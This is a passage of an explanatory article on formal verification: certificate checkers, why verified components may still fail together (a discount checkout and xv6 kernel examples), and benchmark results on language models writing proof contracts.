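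The checkers certified all 3,726 solver queries from 20 Rust packages. The project also found errors in five solvers, and Z3 and a solver called clasp had each reported that a problem had no solution when one existed. So these checks are worth having even for widely used solvers.

A mistake in the code around a checker can also make the program report the wrong result. In an early version, swapping the two commands that report success and failure made the program print "verified" for every certificate it rejected, and it still passed verification. Philipp had the agents extend the proof to cover the choice of command, but the few lines that print the message are still trusted without proof.

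The sorter must also be unable to change the checker's copy of the original list. Otherwise, it could replace both lists with zeros and pass the check. A team can prevent this by running the sorter in a sandbox.

A checker can't make the sorter produce an answer. If the sorter crashes or keeps returning wrong lists, the system needs a fallback, such as a slow sorting function with its own proof. Someone also has to know what a correct answer looks like. McConnell and colleagues knew of more than 100 algorithms with natural witnesses, but no witness can show that a product recommendation is good.

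### Do verified components make a verified system?

De Moura expects verified components to do much more than protect unproved code. He argues that once they are cheap to produce, developers will be able to combine them with confidence. Testing two components separately shows little about whether they work together, but if both are proved against a shared specification, he writes, the combination is correct by construction. He expects this advantage to grow with the size of the system.

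On the programming forum Lobsters, one commenter on de Moura's essay objected that verified code often fails when two components each satisfy their own specification but together break a rule about the whole system.

The shop's checkout can show how. One function calculates a member discount m for an order with price p, and another calculates a coupon discount c. Each has a proof that its discount is never negative and never exceeds the price:

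*0 ≤ m ≤ p*

*0 ≤ c ≤ p*

A member with a coupon orders goods for $50, and each function returns a discount of $30. Both proofs are valid, but the total is 50 − 30 − 30 = −10, so the shop pays the customer $10.

If somebody had required the checkout's total to be at least zero, Dafny would have rejected the checkout, because the two contracts don't imply that requirement. The team could then change the coupon function so that it receives the price after the member discount. Its contract would then be 0 ≤ c ≤ p − m, which implies that p − m − c is at least 0.

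Both sides are partly right. Proofs combine if the contracts fit together and somebody has stated the rule for the whole system. Another commenter suggested that de Moura's "shared specification" means this. But somebody has to write that specification, and while writing it they have to find the mistakes people used to find when they connected the components. In the checkout example, nobody wrote the rule about the total, so the checkout fails.

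Matching components' inputs and outputs is not enough to guarantee some properties, such as freedom from deadlock. Two components that each provably finish when they run alone can still deadlock if they take the same two locks in opposite orders. Their contracts would also have to specify the order in which they take the locks, as the specifications in xv6 do for its basic locks.

Kaashoek and Zeldovich found a specification that was true but too weak. The kernel function `iget` takes the number of an inode, the disk record that describes a file, and returns the inode. Its first specification guaranteed only that the inode would be in use. But another program could delete the file and reuse the inode number for a new file, so `iget` could meet the specification and still return the wrong file's inode. The researchers changed the specification to require callers to show that nothing could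 free the inode in the meantime.

The function that follows file paths could not meet this requirement, which exposed a bug. xv6 let programs go from a deleted directory to its parent and create files inside deleted directories, which could crash the kernel. The researchers found the mismatch only because they were verifying both the caller and the function it called.

AI systems are also much worse at proving connected functions than separate ones. In *CodeWalk*, Fang, He and colleagues (2026) chained verified Rust functions so that each function's result became the next one's input. They then removed the contracts and proof hints and asked models to restore them. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 94% of tasks with one function, 69% with two, 35% with three and none with ten.

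If the only difficulty were getting each function right, the model should have solved about 83% (0.94³) of the three-function tasks. It did much worse because each contract also had to guarantee what the next call required. On 19 of the ten-function tasks, Verus accepted the model's answer even though it omitted required parts of the specification. Newer models would probably score higher, and this one had only ten rounds of repair. Still, a high score on single functions is a poor guide to how well a model can verify a system.

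### Extending proofs beyond the core

To extend a proof beyond the core, a team has to give every surrounding function a contract compatible with the core's. *FM-Agent* (2026) describes writing all these contracts by hand as a major obstacle in large systems.

Language models can write many of the contracts for individual functions. *ConVer* (2026) starts from what a C program should do as a whole, then works down and has a model propose a contract for each function. With three fairly cheap models, it verified 82% to 96% of 45 programs, but only 46% to 62% of a harder set.

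A stable core makes it easier to verify the programs that run on it. When Kaashoek and Zeldovich verified the shell and other programs that run on xv6, they could reuse the kernel's specifications and proofs unchanged. The programs share one invariant, which requires, for example, that the file `/sh` still contains the verified shell. Each verified program has to preserve this invariant whenever it calls the kernel. The kernel's own guarantees don't depend on it, so a team can extend a proof to outer layers without invalidating the proofs of the inner ones.

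HACMS used a similar method for whole vehicles. Engineers wrote a contract for each component, listing the assumptions about its inputs and the guarantees about its outputs, and a tool used these contracts to prove properties of the complete system.

Proved code eventually has to call unproved code, such as an old library. *Verification Modulo Tested Library Contracts* (2026) proposes testing the library's contracts instead of proving them. A language model suggests a contract, a fuzzer searches for inputs that violate it, and a verifier uses the contract to prove the code that calls the library. This worked for 38 or 41 of 43 benchmark programs, depending on the kind of contract. The proof holds only if the library meets its contract, and the library could still violate it on an input the fuzzer never tried.
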